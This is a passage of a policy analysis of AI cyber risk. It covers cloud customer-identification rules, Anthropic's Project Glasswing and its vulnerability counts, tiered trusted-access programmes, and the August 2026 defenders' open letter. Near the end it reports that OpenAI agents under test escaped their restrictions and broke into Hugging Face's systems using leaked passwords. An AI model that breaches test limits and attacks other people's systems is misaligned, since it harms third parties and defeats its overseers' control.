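In January 2024 the US Department of Commerce proposed turning part of this idea into law. According to Arnold & Porter's *Department of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification* (2024), the rule would require American providers of "infrastructure as a service" (rented computing, storage and networks) and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of foreign customers. They would also have to report when such customers used their machines to train large AI models. The Secretary of Commerce could exempt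 some providers and restrict customers from certain countries.

Each provider would need a written customer identification programme suited to its risks, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Proposes KYC and Other Cybersecurity Requirements on Cloud Services*. "KYC" means "know your customer", the banking term for similar checks. A provider would have to report a foreign customer's training work if it knew the work could produce a large model with potential for malicious cyber activity. Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* notes that "knowing" includes wilful blindness, so a provider could not avoid the duty by deliberately staying ignorant.

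Public comment closed on 29 April 2024, and the rule then stalled. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, still listed it as a proposal in March 2025. By then President Trump had revoked Biden's executive order, which was the basis for the training reports. The revocation did not affect the basis for the identity checks, which was an order Trump had issued in January 2021.

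In September 2024 the House of Representatives passed a related measure, the Remote Access Security Act, which would have let the government apply export controls to foreigners who use controlled American chips over the internet. It did not become law in that Congress. The bill was meant to keep certain countries from renting chips they may not buy, and it would have done little to stop a criminal who needs only a few hours on an ordinary server.

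The customer-identification rule would not have stopped Storm-2139 either. The stolen keys that Microsoft traced belonged to real American companies, and the rule would have required providers to check only foreign customers. Even a perfect check of every customer would have found nothing wrong, because the people using the keys had never signed up as customers.

The rule could help against attackers who rent machines openly. If police trace an attack to a rented server, the customer's verified name gives them a lead. The risk of being traced might also push careless criminals towards providers that charge more or are less reliable.

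### Ways around the gatekeeper

Criminals can also deceive identity checks. In a case summarised in internetcases' *Computer Crime*, Microsoft accused a group of using shell companies and forged government IDs to open more than 580 fraudulent business accounts and obtain certificates that make software look trustworthy. The group sold the certificates to people who used them to disguise malware. Microsoft revoked more than 200 certificates in October 2025, but the group carried on, and in May 2026 a federal court in New York granted an injunction against it.

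Microsoft reports more success against Storm-1152, a group that had created about 750 million fraudulent Microsoft accounts. It estimates that seizing the group's infrastructure reduced fraudulent sign-ups by about 60%. There is no comparable figure for the Storm-2139 case, although this one is Microsoft's estimate of the effect of its own work.

A reseller adds another layer between the provider and the user. If a foreign reseller sells to 500 small firms, the provider may know only the reseller's name. The proposed rule dealt with this by placing duties on foreign resellers too. But an American provider would first have to find out that a reseller had been careless, and it can enforce these duties only by threatening to end the contract.

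Some hosting companies welcome criminals, such as RedVDS, which rented out cheap, disposable Windows desktops that fraudsters used for phishing and payment scams. Microsoft links the service to about $70 million in reported losses in the United States since March 2025. In January 2026, Microsoft took it down with Europol and law enforcement in the United States, the United Kingdom and Germany. A promise by the large cloud providers to check their customers would have had no effect on RedVDS, because its business depended on not checking its own.

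Customer checks for rented machines resemble Varian's weakest-link case. If 20 providers check identities carefully and one does not, criminals can use that one. Heim and colleagues accept this problem and argue that other countries would have to adopt similar rules. An agreement limited to closed models could work with far fewer participants. If a developer sells its strongest model only directly and through three clouds, four companies control all legitimate access to it. Anthropic could restrict Mythos Preview to selected defenders partly because so few companies offered it.

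Open-weight models weaken that control. A model with 30 billion parameters, stored at half a byte each, takes up 15 gigabytes and fits on a good gaming graphics card, so its user needs no cloud account. A model with a trillion parameters takes up 500 gigabytes and would need at least seven data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and more in practice. Many criminals would have to rent these chips, but thousands of legitimate firms rent them too, and the provider normally can't see which model is running. A government or a rich criminal group can also buy the chips. Since open-weight models are only months behind closed ones, checks on customers of closed models can delay broad access to a given capability, but probably not for years.

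### When the gatekeeper owns part of the customer

Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019 and also supplied the computers on which OpenAI trained its models. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic and host its models, but they also sell models that compete with Anthropic's. Heim and colleagues would have such companies check developers and, in some cases, cut them off.

The conflict of interest hardly matters when the account belongs to an individual criminal, because closing it costs the developer almost nothing and neither company wants to be publicly linked to an attack on a hospital. It matters much more when the developer itself breaks a rule, for instance by releasing a model without a required test. Suppose a provider earns $50 million a month from hosting a developer and owns 10% of it. If a month's suspension lowered the developer's value by $2 billion, the provider would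 lose $50 million in fees and $200 million on its shares, five times what it would lose without the investment.

Competition could instead tempt a provider to treat a rival's suspicious customers more strictly than its own, or to delay the rival's model for an extra "security review". The records would also be commercially valuable, because if Amazon knows how many chips a competing developer is using, and for how long, it can guess when that developer's next model will be ready. Heim and colleagues acknowledge the antitrust concerns about these close relationships but expect their proposal to have a limited effect on competition, because it covers only very large customers. That addresses the worry about paperwork for start-ups but is less reassuring about conflicts of interest, because the very large customers are the ones that cloud providers have invested in or compete with.

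Ties between cloud providers and AI developers have already led to litigation. ChatGPT subscribers have accused Microsoft of undermining OpenAI by making it use Microsoft's cloud exclusively, according to Law360's *Bryant et al v. Microsoft Corporation*. Microsoft asked the court to dismiss the suit in December 2025. OpenAI now also offers GPT-6 Astra through Amazon, which gives customers a choice but creates another set of records to monitor.

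One remedy would be for the provider to report a developer's computing use to a public authority, which would decide whether to order a suspension. The provider's staff who handle the records would not share them with colleagues who build or sell models. This is slower than letting the provider act alone, so it works better when a safety test is missing than when an attack is in progress.

### The cloud industry's objections

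Much of the objection to the Commerce Department's rule concerned its breadth. *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, an analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster, warned that the rule's definition could cover every sufficiently large AI model and that the identity checks would impose significant duties on providers and their resellers. Small providers would spend the largest share of their revenue on compliance. If a checking system costs $2 million a year, that is 10% of revenue for a provider with $20 million but 0.01% for one with $20 billion. A badly designed rule could therefore strengthen the three companies with the largest conflicts of interest.

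A rule could reduce this burden by applying only above a certain amount of computing, as Heim and colleagues propose. That would exempt most small providers and nearly all ordinary customers, but it would also miss most cyberattacks, which use little computing. A lighter duty might suit those attacks better, such as requiring providers to answer a warning about an attack within an hour and save the records.

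Providers also fear losing foreign business. A German company may prefer a European cloud if an American one has to report on it to the US government. Heim and colleagues recognise this danger and hope that international agreement and privacy-preserving standards can reduce it. That hope is reasonable for allied countries but less so for the rest. Until there is an agreement, each government has a reason to wait for others to impose reporting rules first.

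Privacy is the most serious objection to monitoring what customers ask a model. Microsoft (2025), in its *Digital Defense Report*, calls records of AI use essential for detecting incidents but warns that they can expose sensitive information. A store of everyone's prompts would also attract thieves. Heim and colleagues can answer that their scheme relies mostly on information that providers already hold for billing. This is a good answer for training runs, but it does not help a provider tell whether a customer's request is part of a break-in. Azure's method is a partial compromise, since software reads everything briefly and people read only what it flags. Customers must still trust the provider to keep to that limit.

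Finally, a provider that can suspend customers will sometimes suspend the wrong ones. In 2025 Microsoft cut off services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner, after the European Union imposed sanctions on it. Nayara went to court in Delhi and then reported that Microsoft had restored all its services, according to WorldECR's *Indian court rules for sanctioned refiner in Microsoft services dispute* (2025). The dispute did not involve AI misuse, but a false alarm about hacking could cut off a refinery's email in the same way. Banks face this problem too, and the usual remedy is a way to appeal. Azure provides one by letting most customers explain themselves before a suspension, except in severe or repeated cases.

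Not all cloud companies oppose customer checks. In 2023 Microsoft proposed that companies offering powerful AI should know their cloud, their customers and their content. Microsoft can afford such checks more easily than a small competitor, and mandatory rules would protect it from losing customers to providers that skip the checks. Its support is still useful, because it will find it harder to call a duty impossible after publicly asking for it.

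## Project Glasswing: restricted access to a capable model so that defenders go first

Anthropic gave access to Claude Mythos Preview only to organisations it had chosen. It hoped they would fix important software before other companies released models with similar skills. A cloud provider, by contrast, normally lets anyone open an account and looks for criminals afterwards.

### What Anthropic promised, and what its partners promised

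Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published at the project's launch on 7 April, names eleven partners. Seven are technology companies (Google, Microsoft, Apple, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, Cisco and Broadcom) and two are security companies (CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks). The other two are the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source projects. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access to the model to scan their own and open-source code. Many of these organisations can fix the flaws they find. Microsoft, for example, can patch a flaw in Windows without asking anyone.

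| Who | Promise | Could outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Up to $100 million in credits for using the model | Only if Anthropic publishes what participants used |
| Anthropic | $2.5 million for Alpha-Omega and the Open Source Security Foundation, $1.5 million for the Apache Software Foundation | Yes, by asking the recipients |
| Anthropic | A public report within 90 days on lessons learned and on flaws fixed, as far as it can disclose them | Yes |
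| Anthropic | Practical security recommendations, written with leading security organisations | Yes, but it set no date |
| Partners | Use the model in their defensive work | Hardly |
| Partners | Share information and best practices with each other "to the extent they're able" | No |

The $4 million in donations was the firmest of these promises, because Anthropic had already paid it. The credits are a discount on Anthropic's own product, and Anthropic promised only "up to" a stated amount, so the total could be much smaller. Once the credits run out, participants pay $25 per million input tokens (short pieces of text) and $125 per million output tokens. They can use the model through Anthropic directly or through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services, so three of the partners also sell access to it.

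The partners promised much less. A partner that found 500 flaws, repaired ten and told nobody would still have kept its promise. Most partners already have good reasons to repair their products, but the agreement gives them little additional incentive.

Anthropic reported on 22 May, ahead of its 6 July deadline, in an update also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026). The update gives totals and a few examples but very little about particular flaws in partners' products, because the details would help attackers until users had installed the fixes. That is a sound reason, but without the details outsiders cannot check most of the programme's results.

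### Old flaws in well-tested code

Anthropic announced at the launch that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It gave three examples that the maintainers had already patched. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. A 16-year-old flaw was in FFmpeg, which many programs use to play video. Automated tests had run the faulty line of code five million times without detecting it. Such tests catch an error only if they supply the input that triggers it, whereas a model can read the code and work out that input. The model also combined several flaws in the Linux kernel to turn an ordinary user's account into full control of the machine.

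The May update added wolfSSL, a cryptography library that billions of devices use. Mythos Preview wrote an exploit that could forge the certificates browsers use to recognise websites. A criminal could have used it to run a fake bank site that looked genuine. While testing the model, Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an earlier Claude model.

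Anthropic published hashes of its descriptions of flaws that were still open. A hash is a short code computed from a text, and even a tiny change to the text produces a different code. When Anthropic later reveals a flaw, anyone can compute the hash again and confirm that the description has not changed. The accompanying dates are less reliable, because Anthropic takes them from its own records and warns that they can be earlier than the day it computed or listed the hash.

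### Found, confirmed, reported and patched

Anthropic keeps a public dashboard of the flaws its models have found in open-source software (Anthropic, 2026). The counts for 2 November 2026 cover Mythos Preview and other Claude models.

| Stage | Flaws | Who made the judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Found | 37,966 | The models, without a human check |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 of 6,376 reviewed | Six outside security firms working for Anthropic |
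| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 in 680 projects | Anthropic; 3,225 had no independent check |
| Patched | 629 | Anthropic, which counts the fixes that maintainers have released |

Anthropic uses "disclosed" to mean reported to the maintainers, not to the public. Public notices are counted separately. Maintainers and others had assigned 733 identifiers to these flaws by that date, but one flaw can have two, and some were not yet public.

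The outside firms rejected about 6% of the findings they reviewed, but they reviewed only 17% of what the models had found. Anthropic sends them the most serious findings first, so the 17% is not a random sample. The firms also count a bug as real even if it has already been reported or the maintainers will never fix it, for instance because no attacker could reach the faulty code. Anthropic considers the number of patches a more reliable measure of impact, although patches take time.

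About 4,100 of the confirmed flaws had not gone to maintainers through the reviewed route. Some were duplicates, but Anthropic says many are real flaws it lacks the staff to report. Other people might find these first. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) counted 18 flaws that somebody patched before Anthropic reported them.

The partners' own software accounts for far more flaws. By 22 May the partners and Anthropic had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical. In October Anthropic said the partners had found at least 129,000 verified flaws of all severities between April and July, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. Anthropic's own open-source scans had added 5,500. The partners' figure comes from a survey of some of them, so it depends on how each one counted. Anthropic expects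 the true impact to be at least five times higher, but outsiders cannot test this. If the reported counts are right, about 96% of the verified flaws are in the partners' own code, and only the partners know how many they have fixed.

There is some public evidence that flaws are being fixed. Mozilla has released a browser with its fixes, and a Palo Alto Networks release in May contained more than five times as many patches as usual. Companies that scan their own code also seem to fix it faster. Anthropic reported in May that customers of Claude Security, a scanning product that then ran on a less capable model, had patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, in code they could change themselves.

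### Is 217 or 629 the right number of fixes?

Garrity works for VulnCheck, a firm that sells data on vulnerabilities, and has followed the programme since its first weeks. He is scathing in his latest count, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Only 442 of the year's 93,450 CVE records credited Anthropic, and attackers had exploited only two of those flaws. Anthropic's ledger of individual findings listed 217 as fixed. Since September, the models had produced almost 12,000 more findings, while the number marked as fixed had risen by only 15.

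KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) compared these figures with the dashboard and found them correct but partly misread. The dashboard counts every fix that maintainers have released, whether or not they replied to the report, while Garrity used the smaller number of ledger entries marked "fixed". The difference matters for his claim that repairs have stalled. He noted in September that the dashboard showed 421 patched flaws. By 2 November it showed 629, an increase of 208 in about eight weeks, not 15.

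Garrity's complaint about the quality of the data is stronger. In September he could not reconcile the ledger, the dashboard and the lists of advisories, and he suspected that nobody was reviewing them properly. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. A project that trusted Claude's ratings would have put many minor flaws ahead of more urgent work.

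The low number of exploited flaws is weak evidence against Glasswing. Attackers never use most published flaws, and the programme's purpose is to have flaws repaired before anyone can exploit them. If attackers had exploited 100 of the 442, the programme would have done worse.

Maintainers' experiences differ widely. Anthropic had sent 45 reports to curl, the data-transfer tool, by early November, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Of the 34 that curl's lead developer had discussed, 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were of low severity. But Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, which supports a widely used encryption library, found Anthropic's reports as good as those from people and sometimes better, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers*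 (2026). The article also reports that professional testers checked 97 serious findings from 48 projects and judged 85 to meet Anthropic's standard for reporting, 11 to be real but duplicates, and one to be wrong.

The testers judged one report in 97 to be wrong, while curl's developers judged 19 in 34 to be wrong, but they applied different tests. The testers checked whether the bug was real, and curl's developers checked whether an attacker could do harm with it given how people actually use curl. Experts have also searched curl unusually thoroughly, so it may have few serious flaws left for a model to find.

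Anthropic opened the free scanner behind these 97 findings to maintainers on 8 October. The scanner sends its reports without human review to projects that ask for them. This clears Anthropic's backlog by moving the checking to maintainers, who were already short of time. Anthropic limits this burden by making the service optional and by not applying its 90-day deadline to unchecked findings. Its disclosure policy also commits it to try to agree on a sustainable pace with a project before sending a large number of reports.

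### How long is the head start?

Suppose defenders have confirmed 1,000 flaws and can repair 40 a week. The repairs alone will take 25 weeks, or almost six months. If operators take another six weeks to install the last patches, the whole process will take 31 weeks.

The UK AI Security Institute estimated in July 2026 that two leading open-weight models trailed the best closed models by 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks. If a freely downloadable model matched the defenders' model after 4 months, the defenders would have repaired roughly 700 of the 1,000 flaws, leaving about 300 open to anyone who looked for them. If it took 7 months, the last patch would have been available for about five weeks, but some operators would not yet have installed it.

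The actual patching rate for open-source software is lower than 40 flaws a week. On 22 May the dashboard showed 1,596 reported flaws and 97 patched ones, according to a passage quoted on a mailing list (Openwall, 2026). By 2 November maintainers had patched another 532, or about 23 a week. At that rate, patching 1,000 flaws would take about 43 weeks. Over the same period Anthropic reported about 149 new flaws a week, more than six times as many as maintainers patched.

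The remaining 4,458 reports need not take nearly four years. Some describe no real vulnerability, and Anthropic probably misses fixes that maintainers release without an announcement. The maintainers of 680 projects also work in parallel, so a project with two reports and a spare engineer could finish in two weeks. Among the serious flaws fixed by May, the average fix took two weeks. The head start is therefore long enough for well-staffed projects but much too short for those where one volunteer has dozens of reports to check.

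The AI Security Institute's estimate doesn't establish when defenders' head start will end, because open models may take longer to match the latest jumps in capability. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026), Anthropic said it expected many other AI companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, between December 2026 and June 2027. One such model without good safeguards would be enough to end the head start.

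Attackers could also gain access to Mythos Preview itself. In April Bloomberg reported that a small group in a private online forum had been using the model since the day it was announced. The group apparently got in through a contractor's systems, and reportedly did not use the model for hacking. Anthropic said it was investigating. The incident showed how easily a restriction can fail at one of the many organisations that handle a model.

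Restricted access is another weakest-link problem. If each organisation with access has a 1% chance per year of letting an outsider in, independently of the others, the chance of at least one breach in a year is 39% with 50 organisations and 87% with 200. Adding members protects more software but also makes a leak more likely.

### From a guest list to three tiers

On 2 June Anthropic announced that it was expanding Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries, including companies in power, water, healthcare and communications. It mostly chose organisations where it thought a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, also received access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

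On 21 August Anthropic described a way to help more defenders without giving them the model. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that the greatest risk arises when users can type whatever they like. A security product can instead run Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, in the background and give users only a patch or an alert. Hospital staff could then receive a patch for their own software but could not ask for an exploit. Anthropic had also released Fable 5, a version for the general public that blocks security work attackers could misuse.

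Shortly after Glasswing began, Anthropic started a second scheme that relaxed the safeguards on less capable models for vetted professionals. It merged the two in October. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced three tiers, all of which include the latest Mythos model. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out the conditions.

| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
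|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Incident response, malware analysis, checking flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

Glasswing members move into the Specialized tier, which has the fewest restrictions. Anthropic reviews every application for this tier together with the US government. Applicants for the two higher tiers need background checks, company-controlled devices and phishing-resistant logins. Even in the Defense tier, organisations must replace their API keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December 2026 they may not use long-lived keys. The seven-day rule would have made the keys stolen in the Storm-2139 case useless within a week. Members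 must normally let Anthropic keep records of their use to look for abuse, and Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

OpenAI opened its own programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026, two months before Glasswing. It was broader from the start, since individual professionals could apply by proving their identity and companies could request access for whole teams. In April OpenAI announced that it would admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, and it offered the most thoroughly vetted of them GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model that refuses less security work. OpenAI plans to use Daybreak, its wider programme for defenders, to relax the safeguards on GPT-6 Astra for more users.

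The two companies' policies have since become more similar. Anthropic now admits individuals, and OpenAI has limited GPT-6 Astra's full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. Both let broad groups use a partly restricted model and keep the least restricted one for a few. Like Anthropic, OpenAI decides for itself whom to admit and can close accounts that break its rules.

Their results are harder to compare, and don't show which programme does more for defenders. In April OpenAI credited Codex Security, its scanning tool, with contributing to fixes for more than 3,000 serious flaws. That figure covers fixes by users of one product, many of whom were repairing their own code, while Anthropic's 629 covers flaws of every severity that other people had to repair.

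### Who gets to go first?

Glasswing let one company, Anthropic, decide whose software would be made safer first. JPMorganChase was the only bank among the launch partners, though its competitors face the same criminals. In IT Brew's *Anthropic’s Glasswing spreads its wings*, Jessica Ji of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology asks whether AI companies should be setting the terms of such partnerships and choosing whom to invite. She worries that this could disrupt older arrangements between governments and industry.

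Anthropic can reply that somebody had to choose quickly, and that an open application process in April would have taken weeks from defenders' head start. That was a good answer then, but it has weakened over time. The October rules help because applicants can now see what evidence they need. But a rejected company can only reapply to Anthropic, after seven days, and nobody independent reviews the decision.

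The government's part in the top tier makes Anthropic's choices less arbitrary, but it makes foreign members depend on the goodwill of the US government as well as Anthropic's. Anthropic has reported that a US export control directive required it to suspend all access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5. By 21 August the company was offering Mythos 5 to more customers, so the suspension did not last. While it did, a defender that had built its repair work around Mythos 5 would have had to manage without it.

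Small operators are the other group that may lose out. Ji calls it a "huge, open question" how much the programme will help organisations with fewer resources, because critical infrastructure is so hard to patch. A water company with two IT staff gains nothing from a list of 300 flaws in its control system, but it does benefit if the system's maker repairs them. This is the best argument for having started with large software makers. One patch from Microsoft can protect millions of organisations outside the programme if they install it.

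On 8 October, Anthropic also announced a programme that sends engineers, as well as models, to the defenders of power grids, water systems and transport. In the same announcement, Anthropic (2026) said that Glasswing had uncovered many vulnerabilities but admitted that "we haven’t yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". It probably would not have admitted this if it only wanted publicity.

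The launch nevertheless brought Anthropic publicity. The security expert Schneier called it "a fantastic PR move" in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*. He objected that almost nothing had been patched by May and that Anthropic asked people to trust it instead of releasing details. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the AI Security Institute's simulated attack on a company network, which is evidence against this, but attacking a network and finding new flaws in code are different skills.

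Anthropic benefits commercially. Partners that build their security work around Mythos during the free period will find it inconvenient to leave once they have to pay. But a commercial motive can make the programme last, as Olson's theory of private benefits would predict. The harm would come from exaggeration. If operators conclude from a claim of 129,000 flaws that somebody else is taking care of the problem, they may put off their own repairs.

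### Money for repairs, and the missing independent body

Free use of a model does not pay a maintainer's wages. The software industry learned how little it was spending on maintainers in April 2014, when researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL that let attackers read passwords and encryption keys from a large share of the world's secure websites. OpenSSL had one full-time developer and received about $2,000 a year in donations.

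Within weeks, about a dozen companies, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, set up a joint fund at the Linux Foundation. Each pledged $100,000 a year for three years, and the money soon paid for more OpenSSL developers. The companies solved the shared-library problem described earlier for one library, after a disaster had made the harm from neglect obvious. Then in December 2021 researchers disclosed Log4Shell, a flaw in another volunteer-maintained library that much of the industry used.

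The fund's successor, the Open Source Security Foundation, drew up a plan in 2022 that would have cost about $150 million over two years. Companies pledged some $30 million at the launch. That year Microsoft and Google also put $5 million into Alpha-Omega, which pays for security work at important projects. In March 2026, three weeks before Glasswing, seven AI and software companies and divisions, among them Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, gave the two organisations another $12.5 million. Pooled funding has grown considerably since 2014, but companies have tended to give after a scare, and the amounts are small for companies of this size.

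Anthropic's $4 million follows the same pattern. If an engineer costs $150,000 a year, the money pays for about 27 engineers for one year, while Anthropic has reported flaws to 680 projects. In August Anthropic added a fund of $35 million in Claude credits for organisations that patch open-source software, automate repairs or try new security methods. Credits are useful if a model can write a patch that a maintainer only has to check, but less so if a project has nobody to check it. Anthropic itself says that human review is the bottleneck.

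At the launch, Anthropic suggested that in the medium term an independent body with public and private members "might be the ideal home" for large projects of this kind, but it made no commitment and named no founder or date. Other initiatives have since taken on some of this work. On 2 June, the day Anthropic expanded Glasswing, President Trump signed the executive order behind the Treasury's clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Glasswing widens*. Anthropic says it supports Gold Eagle and Akrites, another joint effort to fix vulnerabilities.

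Both deal with repairs, while Anthropic still decides who may use the strongest models, jointly with the US government for the top tier. An independent body could publish its reasons for admitting one bank and refusing another, and hear appeals. It could also audit the partners' counts in confidence to establish how many of the 129,000 flaws have been repaired, without revealing where the rest are.

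## The open letter of August 2026 on cyber defence

On 27 August 2026 OpenAI published *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, an open letter in which more than 100 organisations, including Anthropic, asked that AI tools and practical help reach many more defenders. Anthropic and OpenAI each decide which defenders may use their strongest cyber models. The letter opens with a warning that AI-enabled attacks will become "far more widespread and sophisticated" in the coming months, with hospitals and water treatment plants among those at risk. The signatories think AI also gives defenders a chance to repair old weaknesses first, and they call this period the "defenders' window".

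Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* pointed out that the letter's signatories made no commitments, set no deadlines and specified no investments. SecurityWeek's headline, *Tech, Cybersecurity Giants Unite Behind OpenAI-Led Cyber Defense Pledge*, is therefore misleading. The signatories introduce their requests with "Here's what we think needs to happen next" and do not name a company that will carry out any of them.

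### Three principles and four lists of requests

The first principle is that current security will not be enough, because organisations have tolerated old bugs, weak authentication, excessive permissions and outdated systems for years. The second is that more defenders need AI that can do security work, and that they should share tools and verified fixes so that one organisation's work protects others. The third is that the response must be collective and worldwide.

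Under the third principle, the signatories say that the worldwide advance of cyber capabilities "can be a net positive", because no single company should control the future. They do not ask any developer to slow down or postpone a model. Their closest request is for "responsible" model access, which could include limits on who may use a model.

The letter's requests fall into four lists. Every organisation should make cyber defence an immediate priority for its leaders, repair its most dangerous weaknesses and check that the repairs worked. It should use cheaper models for broad searches and frontier models for the hardest problems. If it cannot patch a system without interrupting an essential service, it should protect the system in another way. For example, a water company might disconnect a pump controller from the internet until the next maintenance stop.

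Security and technology companies should keep testing their defences against the skills of frontier models. They should help critical infrastructure operators install AI-powered defences, and work with equipment makers on patches and on advice to follow until a patch exists.

The signatories want governments to coordinate defence at home and abroad, pay for the protection of essential services that lack staff or money, and speed up the growth of trusted access programmes. They also want governments to "impose costs on attackers", which could mean sanctions or prosecutions.

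According to the letter, frontier AI companies should provide model access, "significant funding", training and hands-on support. They should also build tools for monitoring AI systems, and make AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) traceable and accountable. Axios also described a request that they give defenders their most capable models during major cyber incidents. This more specific request is not in the letter on OpenAI's website, so it may come from an earlier draft.

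Kumari's *Another AI open letter arrives, but this one is different* praises the letter for giving each group a detailed plan, which earlier calls largely lacked. The division is useful because a software supplier and a ministry can each see which paragraph concerns them. But a plan would normally also set dates and name someone responsible for each step.

### Which requests the signatories control

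| Request | Who must act | Do the signatories control it? | Could an outsider check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix the highest-risk weaknesses | Every organisation | Only in their own systems and products | Patches for products, yes; internal repairs, hardly |
| Test defences continuously against frontier cyber capabilities | Security and technology companies | Yes | Only if they publish the results |
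| Share threat intelligence and tested playbooks | Security and technology companies | Yes | Published playbooks, yes; confidential warnings, no |
| Fund defence of essential services | Governments | No | Yes, in most public budgets |
| Speed up trusted access programmes | Governments | Partly, since AI developers run the programmes | Partly, from published numbers of members |
| Provide "significant funding" and training | Frontier AI companies | Yes | Only if they publish amounts, and "significant" has no definition |
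| Make AI agents traceable and accountable | Frontier AI companies | Yes, for their own products | Partly, by testing the products |
| Invest in private disclosure and verified fixes | Frontier AI companies | Disclosure, yes; many fixes depend on others | Partly, from public records of flaws |

The request for public funding is the easiest for outsiders to check, but the signatories cannot carry it out themselves. Most of what they control happens inside their own companies, where outsiders would have to rely on what each company chose to publish. The signatories could have made their commitments much easier to check by including a few numbers. For example, if ten AI and cloud companies had each promised to train staff at 100 small water utilities by March and to publish a count, anyone could have asked in April whether they had done it.

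The letter has no separate list of duties for cloud providers, although Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft and Oracle all signed it. Their duties fall under the lists for organisations in general, technology partners and, if they develop frontier models, AI companies. None of these lists covers actions that only a host can take, such as suspending a customer whose rented machines are attacking others or saving the relevant records before they expire.

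The signatories propose three measures of progress for security companies: how many organisations they protect, how quickly they contain attacks and whether their fixes work. These measures are sensible because they concern results, but the letter gives no starting figures or targets. It also does not define the terms, so a hospital that has bought a product but never switched it on might count as protected.

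Averages can mislead too. Suppose a security company contained 100 serious attacks last year in an average of ten hours each. This year it again averages ten hours on 100 serious attacks, but it also counts 100 minor ones that it stops in an hour each. Its overall average falls to 5.5 hours, although it has not become any faster. A fixed definition of which attacks count, along with a baseline, would have exposed this.

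### Who signed

The first reports, including OODA Loop's *We have a limited window*, counted 116 signatories. A copy of the list from the same day has 128 names, and a week later OpenAI put the number at more than 150. By then OpenAI had added a form for other organisations to apply to join, subject to approval. Signing required even less of an organisation than joining CISA's Secure by Design pledge.

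Besides AI developers and cloud providers, the signatories include security companies such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, chip companies such as AMD and Arm, and large buyers of security such as Citi, Visa, Mastercard and General Motors. The security blog flyingpenguin sorted the first 116 names and could verify 108, of which 87 were American and only six came from the European Union. It found no government, hospital or water utility among them.

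The blog concludes that the people the signatories want to protect did not sign. This is true of hospitals and water utilities, and their absence is a weakness because their staff could have explained which kinds of help they can use. But the blog is wrong that no operator of the internet's main networks signed, since its own list includes Lumen and Deutsche Telekom. The absence of governments means little because the letter is partly addressed to them. The blog's author has an alternative to promote, an open-source tool that lets operators choose their own models and keep their own logs.

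Apple, Meta, Nvidia and xAI were not on the 27 August list of signatories. They may have been among the more than 20 organisations that joined over the following week, and a company's absence is weak evidence that it disagreed with the letter. Nvidia launched its own security alliance in July, with SpaceXAI (another name for xAI) among the founding members, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House accord a month after the letter.

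Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share AI models, was a surprising signatory. In July, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could attack computer systems with some of their safeguards reduced. TechInformed's *OpenAI and 150 tech firms sign letter urging wider defensive AI access* reports that the agents got around the test's restrictions and broke into parts of Hugging Face's infrastructure to look for solutions to the exercises. Hugging Face later recovered traces of about 17,600 actions by the agents. OpenAI published its full technical report on 26 August, one day before the letter.

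The incident supports the letter's warning, because agents had attacked a real company without a person directing them. flyingpenguin notes that they used leaked passwords as well as previously unknown flaws, and weak authentication is one of the problems the signatories list. The signatories do not mention the incident or ask AI companies to keep models under test from reaching other people's systems, but they do ask the companies to share best practices in continuous monitoring.

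### Selling the remedy

In SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI, Anthropic and 100-plus firms warn AI attacks are about to explode* (2026), John Gallagher, a vice president at the security company Viakoo, said a developer that releases ever more capable models while predicting disaster looked "kind of like an arsonist selling fire extinguishers". Engadget's *OpenAI, Google and dozens of other companies publish open letter* called the letter "half-baked and disingenuous" and compared it to a commercial for AI-powered protection, though it found some of the advice sound.

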